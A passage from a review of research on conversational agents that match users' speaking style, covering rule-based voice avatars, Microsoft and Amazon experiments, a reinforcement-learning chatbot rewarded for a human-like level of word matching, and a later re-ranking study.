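Suppose matching has a correlation of 0.3 with user satisfaction, and a developer raises an agent's matching by one standard deviation. Average satisfaction will rise by 0.3 standard deviations if the whole correlation is causal, by 0.1 if liking, topic and attention account for two-thirds of it, and not at all if they account for all of it. The developer can't tell from the correlation alone which of these will happen.

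Even if the effect of matching were fully causal, it would apply only to the amounts of matching that people normally show. The two speed dates that Ireland and colleagues printed scored 0.54 and 0.77. Reinforcement learning will push the score as high as it can, and we can't learn what a conversation at 0.98 is like from studies of ordinary couples or map-readers.

The evidence from human conversations is good enough to justify testing an agent that matches its users' linguistic style, but not to justify using the matching score as a reward without that test. Ideally, the test would randomly assign users to versions of the agent that differ only in how much they match, then measure what the users got out of the conversation.

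## Voice agents with hand-written matching rules: the Columbia avatar and Microsoft's agent

Between 2014 and 2022, several research groups tested voice agents that matched their users by fixed rules. Programmers chose which features the agent would copy and how closely, and the agent did not learn from users' reactions. If people responded better with the rule switched on, the matching would be the likely cause.

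### The Columbia avatar

Levitan described one of the first such agents in a 2014 doctoral thesis at Columbia University. Levitan, Beňuš and colleagues published the design with three pilot studies in *Implementing acoustic-prosodic entrainment in a conversational avatar* (2016). The agent is an avatar, a face on a screen that gives spoken advice in a card game.

When a player asks for advice, the system sends the recording to two programs at once. A speech recogniser turns it into text, while Praat, a speech analysis program, calculates the average pitch and loudness. The system can work out the speaking rate by counting syllables in the recognised text. Praat finishes before the recogniser, so it doesn't delay the answer.

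The avatar's reply targets the player's values, limited to the range that sounds normal for the synthetic voice. If the player speaks at six syllables a second and the voice sounds rushed above five, the avatar replies at five. Similarly, it answers a whisper quietly but still audibly. The system adds the targets as tags to the text of the reply (for example, "Ask for nines"), and the speech synthesiser adjusts its voice to match. Changing one feature can disturb another (a faster voice may also shift in pitch), but the output followed the targets fairly well. The correlation between requested and actual values was above 0.70 for speaking rate and above 0.90 for loudness.

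The game was a version of Go Fish, in which players try to collect sets of four cards. On each turn, the player had to ask one of two avatars, Bobby or Freddy, which card to request from the computer. Players read in the instructions that one avatar would give bad advice more often, but the program selected every suggestion to keep both avatars' records close to neutral. Players therefore had little basis for choosing between them except voice and appearance, and the researchers used how often players consulted each avatar as a measure of trust.

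In New York, 19 English speakers played with one avatar that matched their speaking rate and loudness and another whose rate and loudness changed at random. They asked the matching avatar for advice more often (p < 0.001) and were less likely to call its voice annoying. But a voice that becomes louder or faster for no reason is odd, so the players may simply have been avoiding it.

The pilots in Buenos Aires and Bratislava used better comparisons. One avatar followed changes in the player's speaking rate, while the other either changed in the opposite direction or kept a constant rate. Matching made no significant difference compared with the constant avatar in either city. Compared with the diverging avatar, it made players slightly less likely to ask for advice (p < 0.1 among 14 Spanish speakers and p < 0.05 among 10 Slovak speakers). The reversal from New York has several possible explanations,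 because the New York avatars had male voices and the others had female ones, and only the New York avatar matched loudness.

### Four rounds in Buenos Aires

Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment*, report a much larger series of Go Fish experiments, with 98 Argentine players. Their avatars copied changes in the player's voice instead of its absolute values:

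change in avatar's voice = (player's current value − player's usual value) / player's usual value

A player's usual value was their average in the previous game. If someone who usually spoke at 4 syllables a second asked a question at 4.8, a matching avatar answered 20% faster than its default, and a diverging avatar answered 20% slower. This rule produces synchrony rather than proximity. The researchers limited the changes to 25% for rate, 10% for pitch and 5% for loudness, because larger changes could sound unnatural.

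Players earned more money for scoring more points, so they had a reason to find the better adviser. The researchers chose the rules for each round after seeing the previous round's results. The percentages below are the shares of requests that went to the adapting avatar, and an asterisk marks results that differ significantly from 50%.

| Round | Adapting avatar's rule | Against an avatar doing the opposite | Against a static avatar |
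|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Match rate | 50.1% | 43.0%* |
| September 2016 | Match rate, pitch and loudness | 57.1%* | 47.7% |
| December 2016 | Match pitch and loudness | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| November 2017 | Match pitch and loudness, diverge in rate | 47.3% | 45.9% |

The matching avatar did significantly better only against an avatar that did the opposite on all three features. A developer is more likely to choose between a matching voice and an ordinary static one. In that comparison, the matching avatar received 47.5% of the 1,155 requests in the first three rounds, so there is no sign that adding matching to an ordinary voice increased trust.

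The December 2015 round appears to be a new analysis of the Spanish pilot, since the two groups again had 14 and 12 players. This time, Gálvez and colleagues left out games in which a player switched between avatars fewer than three times or more than eleven, which removed a third of the games across the four rounds. The pilot's weak preference for the diverging avatar disappeared, and players instead preferred the static avatar to the matching one. With so few players, the conclusion depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

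They also tested whether the size of an avatar's adjustments affected whether players stayed with it. Across all the comparisons with a static avatar, one standard deviation more loudness matching raised the chance of staying by about 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in pitch matching lowered it by 2.8 points, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Advice that lost the player points lowered the chance by about 16 percentage points. Levitan and colleagues found a similar difference between loudness and pitch in recordings of human pairs. Closeness in loudness made speakers seem encouraging, but closeness in pitch sometimes made them seem to be trying too hard.

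These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparisons between avatars because the size of each adjustment depended on how much the player's own voice had changed, which the researchers did not control. A player who speaks more loudly to a favourite avatar will get a larger adjustment from it, and will probably also stay with it. The benefit of loudness matching also disappeared in the last round, when the avatar diverged in speaking rate at the same time.

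### Other games and a preference for divergence

Card-game requests are short and repetitive. *Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction* (Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues, 2018) describes a more varied adventure game, inspired by Harry Potter and played by 32 Slovak speakers. Two owl-like avatars gave conflicting advice at up to 37 decision points. One avatar matched changes in the player's pitch, loudness and speaking rate, while the other changed its voice in the opposite direction. Players never learned which advice was better.

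In pilot tests, players' voices varied so little that the two avatars sounded almost the same. The researchers therefore exaggerated the adjustments, changing the avatar's voice by 7% when a player's changed by 1 to 3%. Women then followed the diverging avatar's advice more often, while men showed no strong preference. The difference between the sexes was significant (p = 0.017). Women also said they liked the diverging avatar more and thought it gave better advice, but they had no preference between the voices, even though the researchers had varied nothing else. Men tended to like the matching avatar more but didn't follow its advice significantly more often.

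People who scored higher on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for variety, also favoured the diverging avatar. Beňuš and colleagues suggest that Slovak speakers may be less used to matching, since they appear to match each other less than English speakers do. This can't be the whole explanation, because an Argentine experiment produced a similar preference.

That experiment used a guessing game in which players and avatars took turns asking about each other's hidden face, for example whether it had curly hair. Each person played against both avatars, then chose one as the opponent for a last game with a cash bonus. This choice was an unusual measure of trust, because a player who wanted to win should choose the avatar that seemed less capable. Beňuš's final report on the project, *Relationship between trust and entrainment in speech* (2018), treats the results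 of *Testing the effects of acoustic/prosodic entrainment on user behavior* (Gauder, Reartes and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that divergence can build trust. But a player might also choose an avatar for being pleasant to play against, in which case the choice would indicate more trust in that avatar rather than less.

Two other experiments found no general effect. When humanoid Nao robots replaced the avatars in the card game, trust was not significantly associated with matching overall. Gálvez, Beňuš and colleagues (2017) varied the voice that read out each statement in a true-or-false game (*Prosodic facilitation and interference while judging on the veracity of synthesized statements*). A summary by the Slovak Academy of Sciences (2018) reports that the voice affected how quickly people answered, but not whether they believed the statement.

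### Microsoft's agent and Tannen's two styles

The avatars in these games said very little and matched only the voice. A team that included researchers from Microsoft built an agent that could chat for 15 minutes and match both voice and wording. The agent used the linguist Deborah Tannen's account of conversational style. "High-involvement" speakers talk fast and loudly, pause little and often overlap with their partner, which for them shows interest. "High-consideration" speakers pause longer, hesitate more and vary their voice less, leaving the other person more room. If a friend describes a holiday, a high-involvement listener might break in with "Where did you stay?", while a high-consideration listener would wait for the end of the story.

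Thomas, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Expressions of Style in Information-Seeking Conversation with an Embodied Agent*, cite earlier findings that differences in style lead to poorer conversations between people. They treat the idea that an agent should therefore copy its user's style as a hypothesis to test.

*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) tested a voice agent that matched the user's conversational style on seven features. Four concerned words: the rate of personal pronouns, the average length of an utterance, and two measures of how often the user repeated content words. The other three were speaking rate, pitch and loudness. The agent averaged each feature over the user's last five utterances so that its style would not change abruptly.

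To match wording, the agent took the ten most likely replies from a language model trained on Twitter conversations and preferred those closest to the user's style. The ten usually meant nearly the same thing, so the choice changed the style of a reply but not its content. To match voice, the agent measured how far the user's voice had shifted from its average and shifted its own voice in the same direction. It needed several utterances to establish that average, so it didn't adjust its voice during the first four. Some replies came from a script that kept the conversation on topic, and the agent could not change their wording to match the user's style.

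Thirty people each talked to the agent for about 18 minutes, and the agent matched the style of half of them. They arranged a lunch, talked about their lives, planned a trip to London, organised a party and discussed films. Matching made no significant difference to the average rating of the conversation (p = 0.84) or of the agent's trustworthiness (p = 0.22).

The effect on trust seemed to depend on the user's own style. High-consideration users rated their trust in the matching agent at 4.56 on average, and in the version without matching at 3.6 (p = 0.027). High-involvement users gave average ratings of 4.3 and 4.36. Hoegen and colleagues had predicted that high-consideration users would respond more to matching, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But only 14 users were high-consideration, and just five of those talked to the version without matching.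 The direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to matching was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.079).

The agent's other faults may have hidden a benefit from matching. In 11 of the 30 conversations, the user and the agent talked over each other, partly because the agent sometimes treated a pause as the end of an utterance. Hoegen and colleagues warn that matching could make such problems worse. If a nonsensical answer makes a user louder and more abrupt, the agent will copy this, which could make the user angrier. They cite research on text chats between people in which similar use of negative words was associated with less trust.

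Hoegen and colleagues also say the 2016 Columbia work showed an increase in the avatar's perceived reliability and likability. This is true of the New York pilot, but they leave out the null and reversed results from the other two cities.

### Adding a face

The same team also gave a version of the agent an animated face. *Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (Aneja, McDuff and colleagues, 2019) compares the two agents. Thirty people took part in the study with the face, again for 15 to 20 minutes each. In the matching condition, the agent matched the user's words and voice and also copied their facial expressions while listening. Users rated how convincing its non-verbal behaviour was from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.33 with matching and 2.21 without (p = 0.0006).

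This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments, but it may come more from the face moving than from matching. An agent that smiled at suitable moments without copying anyone might have scored as well. Two users disliked having their expressions copied and felt a little uncomfortable.

When the agent had a face, high-involvement users found the matching version more lifelike, but high-consideration users did not. With the voice-only agent, it was high-consideration users who had benefited, by trusting the matching version more. Aneja and colleagues suggest that high-consideration users found the imperfect facial expressions uncanny. The differences between the two kinds of user could also be partly due to chance, because the groups were so small.

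The longer conversations also revealed a timing problem. The agent could sound forced if it matched the user too quickly, while matching too slowly might make it start to sound excited after the user had changed the subject. Speech recognition, reply generation and speech synthesis each took about 0.7 seconds, so the agent needed at least two seconds to answer. This delay suits a high-consideration conversation but makes a convincing high-involvement style nearly impossible.

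Apple researchers Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison in *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants*, in which people used an assistant that either matched their style or did not. The researchers could reliably predict each person's preferred style from their personality and feedback. An agent might therefore do better to learn which style its user prefers than to assume the user wants to hear their own.

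### Matching acoustics and emotion in a voice assistant

*Analysis and Utilization of Entrainment on Acoustic and Emotion Features* (Tan, Kargas and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Amazon Alexa, most of which used about six hours of acted dialogue. A man and a woman played user and helper in everyday situations such as calling for roadside assistance. The researchers first confirmed that neighbouring turns were more alike than distant ones in both voice and emotion. They then wrote one matching rule for voice and another for emotion.

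The acoustic rule measured how many standard deviations the user's pitch and speaking rate were from the user's own average, and shifted the agent's voice by the same number of standard deviations from its own average. If a user spoke one standard deviation faster than usual, the agent replied one standard deviation faster than its own usual rate, within limits. The emotion rule described each turn with nine numbers, for qualities such as anger, happiness and how positive the speaker sounded. It averaged the user's emotion with the emotion that suited the text of the agent's reply.

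Listeners heard a recorded line from the user and chose between two synthetic replies, one with matching and one without. Each test collected 3,500 judgments. Listeners preferred acoustic matching by 2.9 percentage points (p = 0.06), which Tan and colleagues count as significant at their threshold of 0.1. Emotion matching made no difference (p = 0.66), although the actors had matched each other's emotions. A stranded driver who is angry about a late tow truck probably doesn't want an agent that sounds angry too. The listeners were judging someone else's conversation, one exchange at a time, so the test doesn't show whether a user would notice or value the small acoustic improvement.

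### Leading the user instead

An agent can also use people's tendency to match by speaking the way it needs them to speak. Speech recognisers have often had trouble with people who shout or pronounce every syllable too carefully. As Gálvez and colleagues relate, Fandrianto and Eskenazi built a system in 2012 that diverged from its users, becoming quieter when they shouted and faster when they over-pronounced. Users then did both less, with a larger drop in shouting.

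The same approach can work for speaking rate and vocabulary. *Studying Mutual Phonetic Influence with a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue System* (Raveh, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2003 experiment in which a simulated dialogue system changed how fast its users spoke. Beňuš and colleagues cite another study in which getting people to match a system's speaking rate improved speech recognition. If a recogniser handles "depart" better than "leave", the agent can ask "When do you want to depart?", and many users will probably repeat the word, as Levelt and Kelter's shopkeepers repeated "at". Matching the user can also help. Lopes and colleagues reported in 2013 that more dialogues succeeded when a system adopted its users' words.

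But people differ greatly in how much they adapt their pronunciation to a voice they hear. Raveh and colleagues built a system that can adopt a user's pronunciation of certain German sounds, such as the long "ä" in *Gerät* ("device"), which some speakers pronounce like a long "e". They tested it with recordings from an earlier experiment in which people repeated sentences after hearing them. For this vowel, 27% of the speakers adapted in at least 90% of their utterances, and 23% adapted in no more than 10%. The researchers did not test whether users liked having the system adapt to them.

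*Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that an agent joining a group can count on people to adopt its way of speaking. The researchers recorded 30 groups of adults and 10 families talking with an animated alien, whose lines a hidden operator chose from a script. Within each exchange, the adults' voices became more like each other's but not more like the alien's. Over the session, children aged 8 to 14 moved closer to the alien on a measure meant to capture the meaning of speech, but further from it in loudness, because they grew louder while its volume stayed the same. The alien always asked the questions, and this role may have discouraged matching.

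### General gains or particular ones

In the avatar experiments, the apparent benefit of matching depended heavily on what it was compared with. Matching did well against random changes, and once against an avatar that did the opposite on every feature, but it never significantly increased overall trust compared with a static avatar. Matching by Microsoft's voice agent had no significant overall effect on trust either, and Amazon's acoustic rule produced only a slight preference among listeners.

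The evidence is inconsistent about which users benefit. High-consideration users responded better in one Microsoft study and high-involvement users in the other, while Slovak women preferred an avatar that diverged. The studies were small, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Among voice features, loudness has the best support, but its estimated effect on trust was small and disappeared in one of the three rounds that tested it against a static voice.

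Matching may still help as part of a wider change in behaviour. Gálvez and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which students teaching a robot learned significantly more when it both matched them and made social conversation. That result doesn't justify rewarding the robot for matching alone.

These agents are also old. Users rated Microsoft's voice agent only 2.2 out of 5 for human-likeness, and more natural voices might make matching either more welcome or more unsettling. A new test would need far more users than Microsoft's experiment, which had 15 in each group and could reliably detect only an average difference of about one standard deviation. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would have required about 400 in each group.

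## A reward for the right amount of matching: the Nara chatbot

The voice agents described so far followed rules written by programmers. A text chatbot built at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan instead learned to match its partner's words through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for a set amount of matching. *Entrainable Neural Conversation Model Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Kawano, Mizukami and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system, and Kawano's doctoral thesis, *Controllable neural conversation model considering conversation structure and context* (2021), gives a longer account. An earlier version, described in *Toward Entrained Response Generation for Neural Conversation Model* (Kawano, Mizukami and colleagues, 2020), used rewards based on which words occur together.

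Kawano wanted to avoid the dull replies that chatbots of the time often gave, such as "I don't know" or "Me too", which made little use of what the user had said. Matching the user's style and vocabulary could help, but Kawano notes that excessive matching leaves a bad impression, and that it may sometimes be better to move away from the user's way of speaking. The chatbot therefore needed a number that sets how closely the next reply should match.

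### The distance between two utterances

The reward depends on a measure called Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) devised in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. A program learns these points from a large amount of text, and words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its words according to how often they occur. The distance between two texts is the least travel needed to move all the weight from the words of one to the words of the other:

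WMD = minimum of Σ (weight moved from word i to word j) × (distance from i to j)

For example, Kusner and colleagues compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois". They first remove common words such as "the" and "in", leaving four words in each sentence, each with a weight of 0.25. The two sentences now have no words in common, but "press" is close to "media" and "Chicago" to "Illinois", so the distance is only 1.07. "The band gave a concert in Japan" is further from the first sentence, at 1.63. If distance were based on a count of shared words, the second and third sentences would be equally far from the first.

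Length also affects the result. "Obama speaks in Illinois" has only three words left to match with four, so some of the weight has to move to a word that matches poorly, and the distance rises to 1.30. Kusner and colleagues warn that this effect may be artificially large in short texts, and chat messages are usually short.

Kawano keeps the common words because they carry much of a speaker's style. The score mixes style with topic, unlike LSM, which ignores nouns and verbs. If a user mentions a dog, a reply about dogs tends to score higher than a reply about skiing, even if both have the same style.

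The measure may also give less credit for synonyms than the example suggests. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, repeated the original tests, in which a program sorts documents into categories. The original comparison had used raw word counts, which make a long document look different from a short one on the same subject. Once Sato and colleagues corrected for length, word counts did about as well as Word Mover's Distance. A variant that gives more weight to rare words did better on five of the eight collections. The Word Mover's distances also resembled those from word counts. Kawano used different embeddings and much shorter texts, so the resemblance may be weaker there, but the reward may still have depended largely on repeating the same words.

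Kawano converts the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = e^(−WMD²)

A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, a distance of 0.5 gives 0.78, and a distance of 1 gives 0.37. Word order makes no difference, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1.

### A target from the human reply

People don't always pick up a partner's words immediately, so *Modeling Interpersonal Linguistic Coordination in Conversations using Word Mover's Distance* (Nasir, Chakravarthula and colleagues, 2019) compared each utterance with several of the partner's following turns and kept the smallest distance. In 145 addiction counselling sessions, therapists whose language was closer to their patients' were rated more empathetic (a correlation of −0.23 between distance and empathy). In discussions between distressed married couples, people whose language was closer to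 their spouse's showed more positive and less negative emotion.

Nasir and colleagues warn that the raw distance also depends on the kind of conversation, for example on whether the topic was fixed in advance. To correct for this, they divide the raw distance by the average distance between utterances in the whole conversation, which strengthened the correlation with empathy to −0.26. Kawano adapts the raw measure without this correction.

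Kawano's version looks backwards. It compares a reply with the partner's last one, two or three utterances and keeps the highest similarity. The training data consist of conversations between people, so the program can do this for the reply that a real person gave. That similarity becomes the target, which is the human baseline for one particular turn. The program then compares the model's own reply with the same earlier utterance and calculates the reward:

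reward = 1 − |target − generated| / max(target, 1 − target)

Here "generated" is the similarity of the model's reply. The denominator, the largest possible error for that target, keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the human reply had a similarity of 0.6. If the model's reply also scores 0.6, the reward is 1. Replies that score 0.3 and 0.9 are both 0.3 away from the target, so each gets a reward of 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Too much matching therefore lowers the reward as much as too little. A word-for-word copy of the user's message, with a similarity of 1, gets only 0.33.

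A lower target reduces the reward for copying even further. If the human reply scored 0.3, perhaps because the person changed the subject, a copy gets a reward of 0, while a reply with a similarity of zero still gets 0.57.

Comparing both replies with the same utterance discourages the model from always responding to the last message. Suppose a user says she is a nurse and, in her next message, that she has two dogs. The person in the training data asked about night shifts, so the human reply is closest to the remark about nursing, with a similarity of 0.6. If the model's reply could be compared with any utterance, a reply with a similarity of 0.6 to the remark about the dogs would earn the full reward. Kawano feared that this would produce a "lazy policy that always refers to the previous utterance", and so fixed the comparison to the utterance that the human reply resembled most. This protection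 has no effect when the program looks back at only one utterance.

Chatbots trained on similar data already tended to rely on the last message. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition in which some models chose a reply from 20 candidates. When the organisers added the partner's last message to the candidates, most of these models chose correctly less often, probably because they relied too much on shared words.

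### Training the model

The conversations came from the same competition. In each one, two crowdworkers got to know each other in character, using short invented profiles with lines such as "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food". Kawano trained the model on 17,876 of these conversations. The human baseline is therefore the amount of matching between strangers making small talk.

The model was small by current standards, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words and a limit of four previous utterances as context. One part of the network encoded each utterance, another combined these encodings into a representation of the conversation, and a third wrote the reply one word at a time. In some versions, an attention mechanism let the third part draw more on some earlier utterances than on others. The model also received the target as an input at every word, so it could learn to write differently for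 a target of 0.3 than for one of 0.7.

Training began with ordinary word prediction, in which the model learned to give a high probability to each next word of the human reply. Kawano then used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. For each word, the adjustment to the model's settings is proportional to

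(estimated value of the word) × (gradient of log P(word | conversation, target and words so far))

The gradient is the direction in which to change the settings to make the word more likely. The value is hard to estimate because the program can calculate the reward only for a complete reply. Kawano estimated it with roll-outs. At each point in a reply, the model completed the sentence five times, and the average reward of the five versions became the value of the latest word. Suppose the model has written "hello, i am". If the versions that continue with "good" have an average reward of 0.9 and those that continue with "from" have an average of 0.6, training will favour "good".

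The word-prediction loss still applied during this stage, to keep training stable. Without it, little in the training would have kept the model's English sensible, because the similarity score ignores word order. A jumble of words at the right distance from the user's message would earn the full reward.

The competition showed how badly a score based on shared words can fail. One of its official measures, F1, counted how many words a chatbot's reply shared with the human reply. Dinan and colleagues made up a sentence from a few frequent words, "i am you to do and your is like", and found that always answering with it scored 19.6, slightly above the best entry's 19.5.

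Keeping a word-prediction loss during training doesn't rule out reward hacking. In another experiment in the thesis, Kawano rewarded a chatbot for replies that a classifier recognised as the requested type, such as a question or a piece of information. The reward greatly improved the chatbot's classifier scores, but human annotators rated its replies slightly less natural than those of the same model trained without the reward (0.85 against 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 2). Kawano suggests that the chatbot may have adapted too closely to the classifier.

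As another safeguard for the matching chatbot, Kawano chose to evaluate the version of each model with the highest total reward among those whose perplexity on a separate set of conversations had risen by no more than one point. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower values are better.

### Do users prefer conversations with more matching?

Before training with the reward, Kawano checked whether the matching score was related to users' ratings. One collection contained 2,483 conversations between people and chatbots from the competition, which the users had rated from 1 to 5. The other contained 3,483 conversations between two people, who had rated them on three questions. Kawano averaged the similarity scores over each conversation and calculated rank correlations with the ratings:

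| Whose matching, and what the rating measured | Looking back one utterance | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| User matching the chatbot, overall rating | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Chatbot matching the user, overall rating | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Two people, satisfaction | 0.13 | 0.10 | – |
| Two people, interest in the topic | 0.11 | 0.08 | – |
| Two people, speaking positively on their own initiative | 0.09 | 0.07 | – |

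These correlations are all statistically significant but weak. Matching accounts for about 4 to 7% of the variation in the rankings in the chatbot conversations, and less than 2% in conversations between people. Kawano attributes the lower figures partly to the length of the turns in the second collection, since the number of words biases the score.

The correlation was about as strong when the user matched the chatbot as when the chatbot matched the user. However, a developer can train only the chatbot. As with human pairs, users may also match more because they are already enjoying the conversation.

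Relevance is another possible explanation. A chatbot that answers a remark about dogs with a remark about dogs will score higher on similarity than one that changes the subject, and users will probably rate it higher too. Kawano accepts that the result may also reflect whether a chatbot could give a relevant reply, since many chatbots of the time could not. But the thesis abstract says the analysis showed that entrainment improves satisfaction, which correlations can't show.

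The quality of the data makes the relevance explanation more plausible. The chatbot conversations came from the competition's "wild" evaluation, in which unpaid volunteers talked to the entries online. Dinan and colleagues ignored its results when judging the competition, because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or didn't follow the instructions. In one, the user kept typing "Bye" and the bot asked about video games. A conversation like this will probably have little matching and a low rating. Many such failures could produce a correlation between matching and ratings even if matching made no difference to users in ordinary conversations.

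Zhang and colleagues used a similar score to measure relevance. In *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation*, they trained chatbots with a reward for similarity between a message and its reply, which they called coherence. They report that the replies became more specific and meaningful, and that people rated them higher than an ordinary model's. Their reward did not target a human level of similarity, so a reward for similarity may improve a weak chatbot mainly by keeping it on the subject.

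### How well the chatbot followed the target

Kawano tested the trained models on 499 new conversations. Among the models with an attention mechanism that looked back at two of the partner's utterances, an ordinary model that did not receive the target earned an average reward of 0.79. The average rose to 0.82 when the model received the target as an input, and to 0.85 when Kawano also trained it with the reward.

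The ordinary model's score is high because replies with moderate matching get a fairly high reward even when the target is well above or below that. For example, a reply with a similarity of 0.45 gets 0.71 if the target is 0.23, and 0.62 if the target is 0.73. The improvement from 0.79 to 0.85 is therefore more substantial than it looks, since it closes more than a quarter of the gap between the ordinary model's score and a perfect one.

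Highly matched replies were still the hardest to produce. In the quarter of the test where the human replies matched most closely, the average reward was 0.62 for the ordinary model, 0.68 with the target as an input and 0.73 after training with the reward. In the quarter with the least matching, the reward-trained model scored 0.91. Kawano points out that the model had no direct way to copy words from the conversation, and that few training examples had high targets.

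The experiment is not a strong test of whether a target prevents over-convergence, because the model tended to match too little. A current language model can easily repeat a user's words, so it would tend to match too much.

Training with the reward also made the chatbot's vocabulary more varied. The ordinary model often repeated the same phrases, as did the model that received the target but had no reward training. When one user was looking forward to moving out and another was preparing for marathons, this second model answered both with "i am sorry to hear that" and a question about pets. A stock reply like this can't fit every target, which may be why the reward made such replies less common.

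But the reward did not ensure relevance. The target for the reply to the marathon runner was 0.73, and the reward-trained model wrote "that is awesome, what kind of music do you like?", which received a reward of 0.55. In another conversation, the user asked whether the chatbot liked hummus. The person in the original conversation had replied that they weren't really a fan and preferred meat, which gave a target of only 0.28. The chatbot answered that it liked to go to the park and listen to music. This answer received a reward of 0.95, because an answer that ignores the question can have the same low similarity as one that addresses it in different words.

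### What the annotators thought

Three annotators judged 240 replies from each model. They scored a reply 2 if it was relevant, natural and interesting, 1 if it was usable but generic, and 0 if it did not fit the conversation. The final score was the one most annotators gave, or 1 if all three disagreed.

| Model (with attention) | Interesting (2) | Usable (1) | Unusable (0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
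| Ordinary model | 33 | 119 | 88 | 0.77 |
| Target as input, no reward training | 44 | 110 | 86 | 0.83 |
| Target as input, with reward training | 47 | 126 | 67 | 0.92 |

The difference between the last two rows is the best estimate of what the reward added, because both models received the target. Most of the gain came from fewer unusable replies. The number of interesting replies rose only from 44 to 47.

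The reward's real effect could be zero, because the difference of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.22 if the replies are treated as independent samples. That difference also comes from a comparison featuring the best model. Kawano tested four pairs of models, each pair with and without the reward. The pairs differed in whether the models had attention and whether they looked back at one utterance or two. The reward raised the average score in all four pairs, by 0.02 to 0.12, with a mean of about 0.07. This consistency is stronger evidence of a small benefit than the single comparison.

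Kawano and colleagues claim only that their model's replies were comparable to or more natural than those of conventional models. The annotators read short extracts and judged whether the next reply was good. Nobody held a conversation with the trained chatbot, so we can't conclude from the results whether users would like or trust it more.

Kawano also did not train a version to match as closely as possible, so we can't tell whether the human target mattered or whether any reward for using the partner's words would have helped. Kanezaki, Kawano and colleagues later compared several matching strategies in *エントレインメント尺度および戦略が対話システムの評価に与える影響の調査*.

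### Choosing the target without a human reply

In these ratings, the chatbot had information that it would not have in real use. For each reply, Kawano gave it the similarity score of the reply that the real person had written. A high score suggests that the person followed up on something the partner said, and a low score suggests that they changed the subject or answered in different words. The ordinary model did not have these scores, which may partly explain its lower rating of 0.77.

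When a chatbot talks to a user, there is no human reply to measure, so Kawano also tried giving the models the same fixed target for every reply. The reward-trained models still did better than the others on the automatic measures, and in some cases better than they had with the human score. They followed the target best when it was close to the median human score. Low targets led to dull replies with little variety. These results suggest that a fixed, moderate target could work, but the annotators did not rate these replies.

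The reward therefore teaches the chatbot to produce a requested amount of matching, but not to judge what amount is right. Kawano proposes that rules or a separate decision-making system could choose the amount, and leaves building such a system to future work.

Even the human score is an imperfect guide, because each target comes from one person's reply and another person might have answered just as well with much more or less matching. For example, someone who hears about a partner's dogs could reasonably ask about their breed or mention a cat. If asking about the breed scored 0.6 and mentioning a cat scored 0.3, the chatbot would lose reward for asking about the breed when the person in the data had mentioned a cat.

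The reward also scores each reply separately. Kawano notes that this ignores the effect of unnatural replies accumulating over a conversation, and estimates that about 30% of the replies were unacceptable. The program uses at most three of the partner's previous utterances, whereas success in Reitter and Moore's map task was associated with adaptation over several minutes.

Kawano cautions that the results are not enough to conclude that highly matched replies always lead to high ratings, because the score captures only a small part of how people match each other. How much people match also depends on who they are and on their relationship. Kawano proposes that future versions take personality into account and let the chatbot move away from a user's language as well as towards it.

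## Closest match or human-like match: tests with retrained and re-ranked replies

Kawano trained a chatbot to match its partner about as much as a real person had, but did not test whether people would prefer closer matching. Kanezaki and colleagues, including Kawano, compared the two in 2024 without using a reward. Their chatbot wrote 40 candidate replies to each message, and a program picked one according to how closely it matched the message.

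### Choosing among 40 replies

Kanezaki and colleagues collected messages from Japanese Twitter, starting with five well-known computer scientists and working outwards through their friends and followers. They kept 300 exchanges from March 2022 for the test. The chatbot was a model that the telecoms company NTT had already trained on Twitter conversations.

The program measured matching in two ways. One was Word Mover's Distance, as in Kawano's reward, but with embeddings that reflect a word's style as well as its meaning. The other used BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context. Kanezaki and colleagues expected Word Mover's Distance to capture style and the BERT measure to capture topic.

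With each measure, the program used one of three target levels of matching. The predicted human level was a separate model's estimate, based on the message, of how closely a person's reply would match it. The actual human level was how closely the reply someone had posted matched the message. The closest match was the level of the candidate nearest to the message.

The program also used the probability the chatbot assigned to each candidate. It combined this with closeness to the target in a harmonic mean, which penalises a low score on either. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for probability and 0.3 for closeness gets 0.45, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.6.

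Crowdworkers read each message with a reply and rated the reply from 1 to 5 on five scales. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the chatbot's most probable reply.

| Reply | Natural | Enjoyable | On topic | Empathetic | Similar style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.65* | 3.13 | 3.72* | 3.46 | 3.39 |
| Chatbot's most probable | 3.27 | 3.00 | 3.47 | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Predicted human level, word distance | 3.34 | 3.12 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
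| Actual human level, word distance | 3.24 | 3.00 | 3.37 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Closest match, word distance | 3.32 | 3.13 | 3.75* | 3.59* | 3.64* |
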